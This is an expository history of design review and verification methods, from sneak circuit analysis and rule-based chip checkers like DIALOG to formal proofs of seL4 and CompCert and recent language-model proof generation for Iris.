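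This approach gives up some independence. Boeing wanted a separate team to do the review because designers may be biased towards their own work. It also valued network trees because they force an analyst to see a circuit differently from its designer. Miller wanted designers to do much of the review themselves, so that they would correct problems properly and learn to avoid them. ECSS takes a middle course by asking for at least one specialist in the relevant kind of design on the analysis team, and for a discussion with the system's designers to screen out false alarms.

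Miller's work also led to a program called SCAT, which the Rome Air Development Center released in 1990. It was an expert system with about 265 rules, and it ran on an ordinary personal computer. The engineer supplied a netlist, a file that lists a circuit's components and their connections. SCAT traced every path between the power and ground points that the engineer specified and picked out the branches that could carry current in both directions, instead of looking for an H or any other shape. A second part of the program applied rules about common design mistakes, such as two power supplies that a switch might connect together.

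The engineer still had to decide whether each path was possible in practice and whether it would do harm. In a simplified version of the Redstone circuit, SCAT listed nine reverse-current paths, although some may have been variants of the same route. In part of the weapons wiring of an FB-111 bomber, it found a possible connection between two power supplies. Both results are weak evidence that the program would find new faults, because the Redstone fault was already famous and analysts had reviewed the bomber's wiring by the older method in about 1975. The developers claimed that SCAT would find many sneak conditions but not necessarily all, and they recommended a conventional analysis later in development.

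### Where the method stops working

Sneak circuit analysis can miss faults, so it is not sound in the sense that a safety argument needs. A computer can trace every path in a netlist, but a reviewer who finds no sneak circuits has shown only that the questions on the list revealed no problem. These questions, or clues, come from experience. When the Apollo work began, the analysts had no accurate definition of a sneak circuit, and they collected the first clues by noticing what their early finds had in common. There is no clue for an unfamiliar kind of fault until somebody finds an example, which would also make it difficult to write similar rules for AI systems.

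The result also depends on drawings that match the hardware. Johnson gives two cases in which the documents would have misled a reviewer. In February 1969, engineers discovered that two explosive-device circuits had been cross-connected between an Apollo spacecraft and its lunar module. The document that defined the connection was so unclear that both sides appeared to be wired correctly. A test revealed the mistake only because the tester happened to use an old battery whose voltage was too low to overcome the extra length of wire. In the other case, managers approved wiring changes in May 1969, but a checkout of the first Skylab command module more than two years later showed that nobody had made them. A reviewer working from the approved changes would have analyzed wiring that differed from the wiring in the spacecraft.

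Finally, the method works best when the parts are simple enough to draw. ECSS considers it particularly suitable for electrical systems and for electronics with relatively few integrated circuits, although the ECSS definition also covers unexpected flows of mass, energy, data or logical sequence, and *Sneak circuit analysis of instrumentation and control systems* (Rankin and Williams, 1974) proposed using the method on industrial equipment as well as spacecraft. If a microprocessor appears on the diagram only as a black box, tracing paths around it is unlikely to reveal much, and SCAT did not trace paths through integrated circuits. To check a chip's design, reviewers needed rules about its internal logic, which engineers began to collect in a different kind of expert system.

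## The case for rule-based review: expert systems for chip design

A program can trace every connection on a chip from its netlist, but tracing alone doesn't show which ones are dangerous. In the 1980s several research groups tried to write down what experienced chip designers look for and have an expert system check for it. Boeing's analysts had applied their sneak circuit clues by hand, but an expert system could apply its rules to every part of a chip automatically.

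### How an expert system reviews a netlist

An expert system stores its rules separately from the program that applies them, which is called the inference engine. The netlist supplies the starting facts. Suppose it records that gate G7 receives the chip's clock signal and that G7's output controls latch L3. (The clock is a regular pulse that keeps the parts of a chip in step, and a latch is a small circuit that stores one bit.) The expert system might have two rules:

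- If a gate receives a clock signal, its output is a derived clock.
- If a derived clock controls a latch, report a timing risk.

The inference engine looks for rules whose conditions match the facts. The first rule matches G7, so the engine adds the fact that G7's output is a derived clock. The second rule then matches, and the program reports L3. The gate delays the pulse slightly, so L3 might store its bit later than the latches around it.

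The report can also include the reasoning. *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD* (Stefik and de Kleer, 1983) points out that an expert system keeps a record of the steps and rules that led to each conclusion. An engineer who disagrees with the warning about L3 can trace it back through both rules and decide whether the mistake is in the circuit or in a rule.

The rules usually come from interviews. A computer scientist watches a specialist solve sample problems, writes the specialist's reasoning as if-then rules, and tries the resulting program on new problems. When the program's answer differs from the specialist's, the computer scientist and the specialist look for a missing or wrong rule.

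### CRITTER: what a signal does and what it must do

*The CRITTER System* (Kelly and Steinberg, 1982) describes one of the earliest programs for reviewing digital circuits, from Rutgers University. CRITTER compared each signal's behaviour, which is what the signal actually does, with its specification, which is what it is required to do. It propagated behaviours forwards, from a component's inputs to its outputs, and specifications backwards, from what an output must do to what the inputs must therefore do. Wherever the two met, it checked that the behaviour satisfied the specification.

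*A Knowledge Based Approach to VLSI CAD* (Steinberg and Mitchell, 1983) describes a circuit that shows why rule-based review is useful. A computer terminal looks up the shape of each letter in a memory chip. The memory needs its input to stay steady for at least 500 nanoseconds, but each incoming character stays steady for only 300. Working forwards from the incoming characters or backwards from the memory's requirement reveals the mismatch, without anyone having to choose a character to type as a test. The designer fixed the fault by adding a latch that holds each character for longer.

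The comparison also shows how much room a design has to spare. If a component responds in 100 nanoseconds and the circuit needs a response within 500, the component has a margin of 400. That margin holds only if everything else stays the same. If two components on one path each have 400 nanoseconds to spare, an engineer may not be able to use both margins. CRITTER recorded where each specification came from and the path it had followed, so an engineer could see which requirement a change would break.

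CRITTER could describe a signal's whole history instead of its value at one moment, and could work with partial descriptions. *CRITTER system*, a doctoral thesis on the program, adds that it calculated bounds when the exact timing was uncertain and reported only findings that seemed unexpected or unusual. This selective reporting was an early attempt to save engineers from reading long lists of routine results.

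CRITTER relied more on tracing signals than on if-then rules. The rules were in a companion program, REDESIGN, which helped engineers modify existing circuits. Both programs were for circuit boards built from standard parts, but Steinberg and Mitchell expected the same techniques to work on chips assembled from standard blocks. They acknowledged that REDESIGN could handle only circuits of limited size and that its methods for tracing cause and effect had shortcomings.

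### Critic and DesignAdvisor

*Critic* (Spickelmier and Newton, 1988), developed at Berkeley, was closer to a standard expert system. It read a circuit description and a knowledge base for one design style and one manufacturing technology. The knowledge base described the basic components and the larger structures that designers build from them, and it contained rules for recognising errors. Some errors were easy to see, such as a transistor connected to the wrong power supply. Others involved timing, or whether engineers would be able to test the finished chip. Because Critic kept this knowledge separate from the program, a team using a different technology could in principle replace the knowledge base without changing the program.

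NCR, an American computer company, turned the idea into a product. *An Expert System Application in Semicustom VLSI Design* (Steele, 1987) describes a prototype that read a netlist and advised on a chip's performance, ease of manufacture and testing, and overall quality. The finished program, DesignAdvisor, automated much of a design review that engineers had done by hand. According to Tech Monitor, NCR first offered it as a remote service for $4,000 per analysis and estimated that it could shorten a design project by weeks or months.

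The company's patent, Winchell and Steele's *Method for providing an improved human user interface*, gives some idea of what the program found. One screen lists three places where a derived clock made a circuit risky. Another warns that the designer has provided no way to reset a particular latch, so the chip is likely to malfunction. This kind of fault can be hard to notice in simulation if the latch happens to start with the right value.

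Winchell and Steele acknowledge that such programs were hard to use. Chip designers could rarely communicate with an inference engine, its advice was often cryptic, and an analysis could take so long that people stopped it early and lost everything it had found. NCR's interface saved partial results, offered explanations at several levels of detail, and displayed each warning beside the relevant part of the circuit drawing. A designer could also reject a warning and record why. In one example, the reason is a technical refinement in the circuit. The record lets a colleague check the reason later, in case the designer was wrong to reject the warning.

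### DIALOG's objections to simulators and rule checkers

The most detailed account of a rule-based chip reviewer comes from IMEC, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium. *Electrical Verification Using Rule Based Programming and Symbolic Analysis*, written in about 1988 by Bolsens, De Rammelaere and colleagues, describes a program called DIALOG and explains why they thought existing tools were inadequate.

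Most designers looked for errors by simulation. Bolsens and colleagues objected that simulation took a lot of computer time and could still miss unexpected problems. When a simulation produced a wrong output, it did not show where in the circuit the error had started.

The usual static alternative was an electrical rule checker, a program that looked for a fixed set of forbidden patterns. Bolsens and colleagues found these checks useful but shallow. The checkers also reported huge numbers of false and repeated errors because they didn't take into account what the circuit was meant to do. For example, a checker might report a short circuit that occurs only when two signals are both on, even though another part of the chip prevents this.

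Earlier expert systems were easier to extend than rule checkers, but Bolsens and colleagues said that these systems could handle only a few hundred components and that their rules were too ad hoc to give reliable coverage. DIALOG therefore started from a set of conditions that together guarantee that a circuit works, though a circuit that fails one might still work. The conditions cover the values that signals settle to, whether stored bits keep their values, and timing. DIALOG checked the first two and left timing to other programs, so it could not detect an error caused by a signal arriving late.

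### Dividing the chip into blocks

DIALOG treated each transistor as a switch between two points in the circuit. Since analysing thousands of switches together would take too long, it divided the chip into small blocks and checked each one separately.

A simple way to divide a chip is to group all the transistors that have a direct path between them. This works badly in designs that pass signals straight through chains of transistors, because one group may then contain thousands. Another problem is that a transistor can carry current both ways, so a program may treat two parts of a circuit as feeding into each other when the designer meant signals to flow only from the first to the second. Bolsens and colleagues show this happening in a small multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs. The apparent feedback loops are harmless, but reporting them could hide more important errors.

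DIALOG worked out the intended directions from a few general principles. One is that every point in a circuit contributes to the circuit's function, so signals must arrive there and leave. If all but one of the connections to a point are known to bring signals in, the remaining connection must carry them out. By applying such rules repeatedly, the program determined the direction of many transistors without help from the designer, and could then divide the large groups into smaller blocks.

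These deductions assume that the circuit's logic is correct and that only its electrical behaviour is in doubt. If a designer has left in a useless wire, the principle that every part contributes to the circuit's function is false, and the program may infer the wrong direction. DIALOG could sometimes catch this mistake in a later check, which reported an error when the electrical behaviour contradicted the inferred direction.

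### The gated-clock rule

Designers sometimes need a latch to keep its bit for several clock cycles. One way is to pass the clock through a gate along with a control signal, so that the pulse reaches the latch only when the control signal allows it. The result is called a gated clock. Bolsens and colleagues print the rule that DIALOG used to recognise one on a chip with two clocks that are never on together. Phase 1 is the time when clock 1 is on and clock 2 is off. If a known clock influences a point in the circuit, that point is a gated clock for phase 1 as long as:

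1. for every combination of inputs, it has a conducting path either to the power supply or to ground, but not both;
2. outside phase 1, the path to ground always conducts, so its value is 0;
3. during phase 1, the path to ground does not always conduct, so its value can be 1.

An AND gate with inputs clock 1 and a control signal E meets all three conditions. Its output is 0 whenever clock 1 is off, and it becomes 1 in phase 1 if E is on. If the designer uses an OR gate by mistake, condition 2 fails. When E is on, the output stays at 1 after clock 1 goes off, and a latch it controls may accept data at the wrong time. Someone who tests the OR gate only with E off will see its output follow the clock.

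DIALOG wrote each condition as a logical formula and used a separate program to check whether the formula held for all values of its variables, so it did not have to find the bad value of E by trial and error. This check is a small proof within a rule-based review. The designer still had to specify which signals were the clocks, how the phases were defined, and that the clocks never overlapped. Once the rule identified a gated clock, DIALOG could apply the rule again to the points that clock influenced.

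A similar rule tests whether a point keeps its stored bit when it should. The output of one adder circuit passes this test because another point in the adder is always 0 during the relevant phase. DIALOG takes this into account and so avoids the false alarm that a checker would raise if it considered the output in isolation.

### Whether a fault can affect an output

DIALOG used the same kind of logical analysis to decide which faults to report. Suppose a fault makes the value of point n unreliable whenever signal a is 1. The chip's output is n AND c, and c is always the opposite of a. Whenever the fault occurs, c is 0, so the output is 0 whatever the value of n, and the fault cannot change the result.

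The program checked two things before reporting a fault as an error. It first checked that the rest of the circuit could actually supply the inputs that cause the fault. It then looked for a case in which the fault would make a difference further on. If f is the output, there must be some input that causes the fault and for which

f(n = 0) ≠ f(n = 1).

In the example, both sides are 0 whenever a is 1, so DIALOG would not report the fault.

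This check can involve very long formulas, so Bolsens and colleagues looked for places where the program could skip it. Dependencies like the one between n and c arise because a signal splits into branches that later meet again. If no branches meet, a block's inputs are independent, so any combination can occur and any fault in the block will reach an output for some input.

The filter removes many false alarms, but it checks only whether the chip computes the right values. A path from the power supply to ground may waste power even if it never changes an output.

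### The charge-sharing rule

A chip can store a bit as electric charge on a small piece of wiring. If a transistor then connects that wiring to other pieces that have no source of charge, the charge spreads over all of them and the voltage falls. Designers call this charge sharing. If the voltage falls too far, the next gate may read a stored 1 as a 0.

The outcome depends on capacitance, which measures how much charge a piece of wiring holds at a given voltage. Let C be the capacitance of the wiring that stores the bit and c the total capacitance of everything that becomes connected to it. If the other pieces start at zero volts, the fraction of the original voltage that remains is

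C / (C + c).

DIALOG required the capacitance of the storing wiring, C, to be more than three times that of the rest, c, which means that more than three-quarters of the voltage remains. If the storing wiring has 50 femtofarads and the rest has 10, the circuit passes because 50 is more than 30, although DIALOG warns that the circuit relies on charge sharing. In this case, 50/60, or 83 per cent, of the voltage remains. If the rest has 20 femtofarads instead, the storing wiring would need more than 60 to pass, so DIALOG reports an error. Only 50/70, or 71 per cent, of the voltage remains.

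In a simulation, this fault appears only if someone chooses inputs that isolate those pieces of wiring and the simulator models charge. DIALOG found the connection by analysing the circuit's paths. But the factor of three is a rule of thumb, and 71 per cent of the voltage may be enough for some gates, in which case the error is a false alarm.

When a rule of thumb was not good enough, DIALOG ran a simulation. If it found an input that opened a path from the power supply to ground, it simulated only the transistors on that path, with that input, to find the resulting voltage. A voltage too far from both the voltage for 0 and the voltage for 1 meant that the transistors were the wrong size. Static review thus limited the simulation to one input and a few transistors.

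### What DIALOG found

Bolsens and colleagues tried the program on real designs and reported how long six of them took.

| Circuit | Transistors | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit divider | 220 | 1.5 |
| 8-bit shifter | 240 | 10 |
| 4-bit arithmetic unit | 292 | 4.3 |
| 8-bit comparator | 1,560 | 36 |
| 8-bit arithmetic execution unit | 2,414 | 90 |
| 24-bit comparator | 3,880 | 400 |

The program found several errors that other verification steps had not reported. In an arithmetic unit, the designer had connected the clocks wrongly. A shifter, which moves the bits of a number to the left or right, was wrongly connected to power and ground and gave bad results for some inputs. Other findings included charge-sharing problems and missing circuitry to refresh stored bits.

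This is evidence that DIALOG could find defects that people had missed in practice, but it was not a controlled comparison. Bolsens and colleagues don't describe how thorough the other steps were, and they give no figures for false alarms or for errors that DIALOG missed. The shifter may also have been small enough to test completely, so a longer simulation might well have found its fault. If it had eight data bits, three bits to set the distance and one to set the direction, it had only 4,096 possible inputs.

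The times also suggest that DIALOG would have struggled with much larger chips. The largest circuit had already taken almost seven hours, and the 24-bit comparator took 11 times as long as the 8-bit one with about 2.5 times as many transistors. If the time kept growing at that rate, a chip with 100,000 transistors would have taken about four years. That estimate is weak because it rests on only two circuits, and Bolsens and colleagues expected to make the program much faster.

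### Why expert systems did not take over

The people who built these programs gave several reasons, starting with the work needed to collect the rules. Stefik and de Kleer estimated that an expert system generally took several years to develop, partly because experts can rarely explain what they know. Steinberg and Mitchell thought that their next program, a chip design assistant, might need several thousand rules. They hoped it could learn some of them from cases where designers rejected its advice, but admitted that it would be difficult to turn one designer's choice into a suitably general rule.

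Even a large collection of rules would leave gaps. Stefik and de Kleer warned that expert systems lacked common sense and could fail in surprising ways on problems slightly different from the ones they were built for. After studying many designs, Bolsens and colleagues decided that rules alone could not represent everything a designer knows, so they wrote ordinary procedures for some tasks, such as tracing a fault to an output.

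The rules also needed continual maintenance. Critic's knowledge base contained constants for a particular manufacturing process, so a new process meant revising them. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics*, an article on programs that comment on a designer's work, argues that nobody can anticipate all the knowledge such a program will need, because design fields keep changing. One remedy was to let designers edit the rules, but the article argues that this is insufficient because designers also need to organise the knowledge to suit their own view of a problem.

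Simpler rule checkers survived, perhaps because fixed rules about wiring need less upkeep than a model of an expert's judgement. *CircuitLM* (2026), for example, describes a system that generates circuit diagrams from written requests. The system uses an electrical rule checker to grade faults in the connections and a language model to look for flaws that depend on context, which standard checkers miss. Bolsens and colleagues made much the same complaint about rule checkers almost four decades earlier.

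### Reviewing the expert systems themselves

Reviewing expert systems, an early form of AI, seemed more feasible than reviewing a neural network does, because each rule was a readable statement about the world and a reviewer could ask a specialist whether it was true. But Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, quotes the software engineer David Parnas as saying that rules obtained by studying people turn out to be "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". People who built these programs tended to add a rule whenever they met a case that the existing ones did not handle, which made the programs' behaviour hard to predict.

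Several groups wrote programs to check the rules without running the expert system. Rushby describes one called CHECK, which looked for problems such as:

- conflict, where two rules have the same conditions but contradictory conclusions
- redundancy, where one rule adds nothing to another
- circularity, where a chain of rules leads back to its starting point
- unreachable conclusions, which neither answer the user's question nor help any other rule to do so
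- dead ends, where a rule depends on a fact that no other rule can establish and the user cannot supply

CHECK and similar programs mostly compared rules two at a time, and Rushby shows that this is not enough. His example uses letters, but the same pattern could occur in a lift:

- If the fire alarm sounds or the power is failing, start an evacuation.
- If the power is failing or the doors are blocked, enter standby.
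- During an evacuation, move the lift.
- In standby, do not move the lift.

When the power is failing, these rules require the lift both to move and not to move. A check for conflicting pairs misses this contradiction because no two of the rules have the same conditions.

Bellman and Walter, whose method Rushby explains, found such conflicts by collecting all the conditions that lead to each conclusion. In this example, the lift moves if there is a fire alarm or a power failure, and it stays still if there is a power failure or a blocked door. A program then checks whether the conditions for moving and for staying still can both be true at once. They can, because a power failure satisfies both.

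The same method finds missing rules. In an example that Rushby takes from Bellman and Walter, a set of rules should give a quantity the value high, medium or false, depending on a condition A and a whole number v. When A is false, the rules cover every v below 6 and above 6, but not 6 itself. A theorem prover (a program that looks for mathematical proofs) could not prove that the rules covered every case. When Rushby changed "less than 6" to "6 or less", the prover found a proof in a couple of seconds. A tester would have noticed the gap only by trying exactly 6 while A was false.

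Readable rules did not always have a clear meaning. For example, the rules "if p, then q" and "if p and r, then not q" are consistent in ordinary logic, since both are true whenever p is false. In an expert system, they conflict as soon as p and r are both true. The result may then depend on the order in which the inference engine applies the rules, so a reviewer has to understand the engine as well. Rushby criticised the existing checkers because none came with a formal definition of consistency or completeness.

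The checkers nevertheless found many problems. Their supporters took this as proof that the checkers worked, but Rushby suggested that it might instead show how unreliable rule bases were. If such crude tools found so many problems, deeper ones probably remained. He cited Pearce's comparison of two expert systems that diagnosed faults in a satellite's power supply. Specialists had written the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checker found seven problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated faults. A program had generated the second system's 75 rules from a model of the power supply. The checker found no problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed all 14 faults. It also took half as long to develop.

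Fourteen faults are a small sample, and the comparison doesn't show that the seven problems caused the four wrong diagnoses. But it supports Rushby's view that engineers should review the model from which a program generates the rules, just as they review source code instead of machine instructions. The model describes how the power supply works, so an engineer can compare it with the satellite.

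Few expert systems had a precise specification, so Rushby doubted that anyone could prove most of them fully correct. He suggested proving instead that they could not go badly wrong. For example, one program planned how to load cargo into an aircraft that might have to unload it in flight. Engineers could specify that the aircraft must stay balanced during unloading, and might be able to prove that every plan met this requirement, even if they could not prove that the plan was the best one. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, then explored how to verify safety and reliability properties in a prototype that diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with thrusters for astronauts. *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes how Lockheed's general-purpose rule-checking tools performed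 on the same prototype.

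## The case for proof: formal verification and its limits

Rule-based reviewers sometimes had to prove facts about a design. DIALOG, for example, checked that a clock condition held for every combination of signals. Advocates of formal verification want to do this for the whole system. A proof covers every input included in its statement. If an engineer proves that no current can reach the lift's motor while the doors are open, she has excluded every route to that failure, including those that testers have not tried and the rules do not cover.

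Wagner (1977), in *Hardware Verification*, made an early version of this argument after several years of working with simulators. Besides the usual problem that simulation is rarely exhaustive, he objected that it relies on assumed starting values and delays, which may be very different from those of the real parts. He proposed to describe both the device and its components in one formal language, then manipulate the formulas to prove that the connected components did what the device should do. An engineer who used a ready-made adder chip would only have to show that it received the right signals. Such a proof showed that the circuit worked at some slow enough speed, but not how fast it could run.

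The same idea applies to software because, as Klein puts it in *Correct OS kernel?*, programs are just mathematics in the end. There are three main ways to do the mathematics.

### Model checking

Model checking is exhaustive testing of a model. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. The model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible step, and repeats this from each new state it reaches until no new ones appear. If it reaches a forbidden state, it prints the path that led there.

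Suppose that a lift's door is open or closed, its motor is on or off, and its controller is either idle or ready to start, which makes eight states. The steps are:

- if the door is closed and the motor is off, an idle controller can become ready
- a ready controller turns the motor on and becomes idle again
- while the motor is off, a passenger can open or close the door
- a running motor can stop

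The model checker starts with the door closed, the motor off and the controller idle, and finds a failure after three steps. The controller checks the door and becomes ready, the passenger opens the door, and the controller starts the motor without checking again. A tester would have to press the door button in the brief gap between the check and the start to find this failure.

One fix is to disable the door button while the controller is ready. The search then reaches only four states, and none of them has the motor on with the door open. This proves that the model is safe, whatever order the steps occur in.

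The difficulty is that the number of states multiplies with every part an engineer adds, a problem called state explosion. Ten of these lifts have 8^10, or about a billion, combined states. A kilobyte of memory has 2^8192, or about 10^2466. Model checkers can use one formula to represent a huge number of states, and can skip states that differ only in unimportant ways, but a large enough system still has too many states to check. Engineers therefore leave details out of the model, and the proof doesn't cover what they leave out.

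### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation computes with a summary of the states instead of listing them. In its simplest form, interval analysis, the summary is a range. If x lies between 1 and 10, then x + 1 lies between 2 and 11. This one calculation shows that a program that divides by x + 1 can never divide by zero for any value of x in that range.

The drawback is false alarms. Suppose the program divides by x − x + 1 instead, where x is between 1 and 10. The tool first computes the range of x − x. It treats the two occurrences of x as separate numbers, so it gets a range from 1 − 10 = −9 to 10 − 1 = 9. Adding 1 gives a range from −8 to 10. This range includes zero, so the tool warns of a possible division by zero, although the value is always 1. More elaborate versions track relationships between variables, which removes some false alarms but takes more time and memory.

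Ranges can also cover the middle values that worst-case testing misses. The power in the earlier resistor example was P = 100R / (10 + R)^2. For R between 1 and 100, the numerator lies between 100 and 10,000 and the denominator between 121 and 12,100, so P lies somewhere between 0.008 and 83 watts. These bounds are correct but too wide to be useful, since the real maximum is 2.5 watts. The usual remedy is to divide the range into smaller pieces. For R between 9 and 11, the same calculation puts P between 2.04 and 3.05 watts, which proves that a one-watt resistor overheats at every setting in that piece.

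Loops need an extra step, because a range may keep growing with every pass. The tool tries a range meant to cover all the passes, with no upper limit if necessary, and checks that the values would stay inside it after another pass. The result remains sound, but a range wider than necessary can cause more false alarms.

### Theorem proving

In theorem proving, a person writes a proof, usually with some automatic help, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Isabelle, Coq and Lean work this way. The method can handle infinitely many states because algebra can describe them all at once.

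A program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n using a counter i and a total s, both starting at 0. On each pass it adds 1 to i and then adds i to s, and it stops when i reaches n. The proof that the program is correct depends on an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. The invariant for this program is s = i(i + 1)/2.

1. At the start, i and s are both 0, so the invariant holds.
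2. If it holds before a pass, the pass adds i + 1 to the total, which becomes i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i, so the invariant still holds.
3. When the program stops, i is n, so the total is n(n + 1)/2.

These three steps cover every n, and finding the invariant is most of the work. The proof is valid, but it assumes that numbers can grow without limit. If the computer stores the total in 32 bits, the largest value it can hold is 4,294,967,295, and the program gives wrong answers from n = 92,682 upwards.

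### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that always proves or refutes such statements correctly without human help. If a yes-or-no question about what programs compute has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no program can answer it correctly for every program.

To see why, suppose a tool could always determine whether a program ever outputs 0. For any program P and its input, we could write a program Q that runs P silently and then outputs 0. Q outputs 0 exactly when P finishes, so the tool's answer about Q would reveal whether P finishes.

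Alan Turing showed that no tool can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the tool to its own code and then did the opposite of what the tool predicted, running for ever if the prediction was that it would finish and stopping if the prediction was that it wouldn't. The argument extends to other questions about what programs compute. Given any program P, a programmer could write a second program that runs P, discards its output, and then runs a program R for which the answer to the question differs from the answer for a program that never outputs anything. The second program behaves like R if P finishes and never outputs anything if P doesn't, so a tool that could answer the question for every program could also determine whether P finishes.

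An automatic analysis of general programs must therefore miss some defects, raise some false alarms, or sometimes fail to answer. Interval analysis, for example, can raise false alarms. Theorem provers avoid the problem by relying on people to find the difficult steps, and may give no answer if nobody finds them.

The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but proofs about particular programs are still possible. A line of algebra is enough to show that x − x + 1 is never zero. Programmers can also write in a style that makes proof easier, for example by avoiding language features whose effects are hard to predict.

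Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a model checker could in principle settle any such question about it, but state explosion prevents this in practice.

### seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware, and a microkernel is one kept as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a machine-checked proof that the microkernel's C code always does what its specification requires. The code is 8,700 lines long, including some start-up code that the proof omits.

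The proof relates three levels of description of the kernel. The top level is an abstract specification of what each operation should do, the middle is a detailed design translated automatically from a working prototype, and the lowest is the C code. The proof shows that whenever a lower level takes a step, the level above allows a matching step, after which the two still correspond. Since this holds for every step, it holds for any sequence of steps.

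The model lets programs running on the kernel do anything, so the result covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no program can subvert it with a badly formed request.

The team needed about 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel and about 20 to prove it correct, although 9 of those went into tools and libraries that others could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, including its libraries. Adding one feature later changed less than 5 per cent of the code but required about a person-year of re-verification, because it broke invariants that other parts of the kernel relied on.

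Before proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or code that someone had forgotten to update. For example, the hardware returned 0xFF to signal that no device needed attention, but one line checked for zero. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. This is good evidence that proof finds defects that ordinary use misses, but it is weaker evidence against testing, since student projects don't test code systematically.

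Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct, and they left out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They later removed some of these assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a further proof that the kernel's machine code correctly implements the C code. Users still have to trust the hardware but, as the microkerneldude blog explains, they no longer have to trust the compiler or hope that its developers interpreted C the same way the kernel's developers did.

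Klein and colleagues (2009) accept the cynic's objection that such a proof shows only that the program has precisely the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the abstract specification is easier to reason about, because it uses simpler concepts and is about a third the size of the code when both are written in the same notation. They add that the proof excludes whole classes of bugs, such as crashes, whatever the specification requires.

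### Looking for bugs in verified software

If proof works as claimed, testers should find few bugs in verified software, and those bugs should lie outside what the proof covers. Two groups have tested this prediction.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They translated each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

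One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found six mistranslations caused by the front end, the part that first reads and interprets the program, which the proof did not cover. One program compared −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1. The result should always have been that −1 was smaller, but the version CompCert compiled gave the opposite result.

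Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert could follow the description correctly and still produce an instruction the processor didn't have. The developers had expected the assembler, the program that handles the next stage, to catch numbers that didn't fit, and it did.

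Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in CompCert's middle end, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster, though they found bugs in the middle ends of all the other compilers they tested. After the developers extended the proof to more of the front end, testing that took about six years of processor time found no mistranslations in the newest version. Csmith, which generated the test programs, concentrates on the middle end, so this is a demanding test of the proof. But it did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or several other features, so the result provides little evidence about those.

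A distributed system keeps copies of data on several computers, which follow a protocol to stay consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three formally verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
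|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a sample program repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so the check could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed, whatever the program did |

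Most of the bugs in the connecting code broke assumptions that the verified part relied on. For instance, one server assumed that a single read from the network would always return a client's whole request. Another crash occurred in code that a tool had generated from the verified source. A function ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof was still valid because it did not cover memory use.

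The other specification bug shows how a correct proof can mislead. IronFleet's program ignored duplicate requests, as most users would expect, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour did not include the feature.

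In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in how the verified systems implemented their protocols. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. But the locations of the bugs fit the provers' claim. A verified part can violate its specification only if the program has a mistake and the tools or assumptions have a matching one that hides it.

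### Proofs written by AI

Cost has been the main practical objection to proof. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold et al., 2023) notes considerable disagreement about whether proof is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. Language models might lower the cost by writing proofs. A model can make many mistakes along the way without making the finished proof less reliable, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps.

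*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested whether a language model could write proofs for Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Proving a single Iris lemma, a smaller theorem used in a larger proof, can take an expert hours or days. Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas, kept the statements, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new proofs. When Coq rejected an attempt, the model received the error message and tried again, up to 30 times.

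The model proved every lemma, 79 per cent of them on the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. Earlier automatic systems for Coq typically proved 12 to 48 per cent of their targets, which were mostly easier. The original Iris proofs are public, so they may have been in the model's training data. Kan and colleagues argue against memorisation because the new proofs differ from the old ones, except in trivial one-line cases. The model also proved 72 lemmas from an unfinished version of Iris for Lean. There were no Lean proofs of these lemmas to copy, although proofs of the corresponding results existed in Coq.

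Other results are less impressive. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), language models failed to prove a theorem from seL4 even after several rounds of corrections. The two studies used different methods and targets, so the contrast doesn't show that seL4 is beyond current models.

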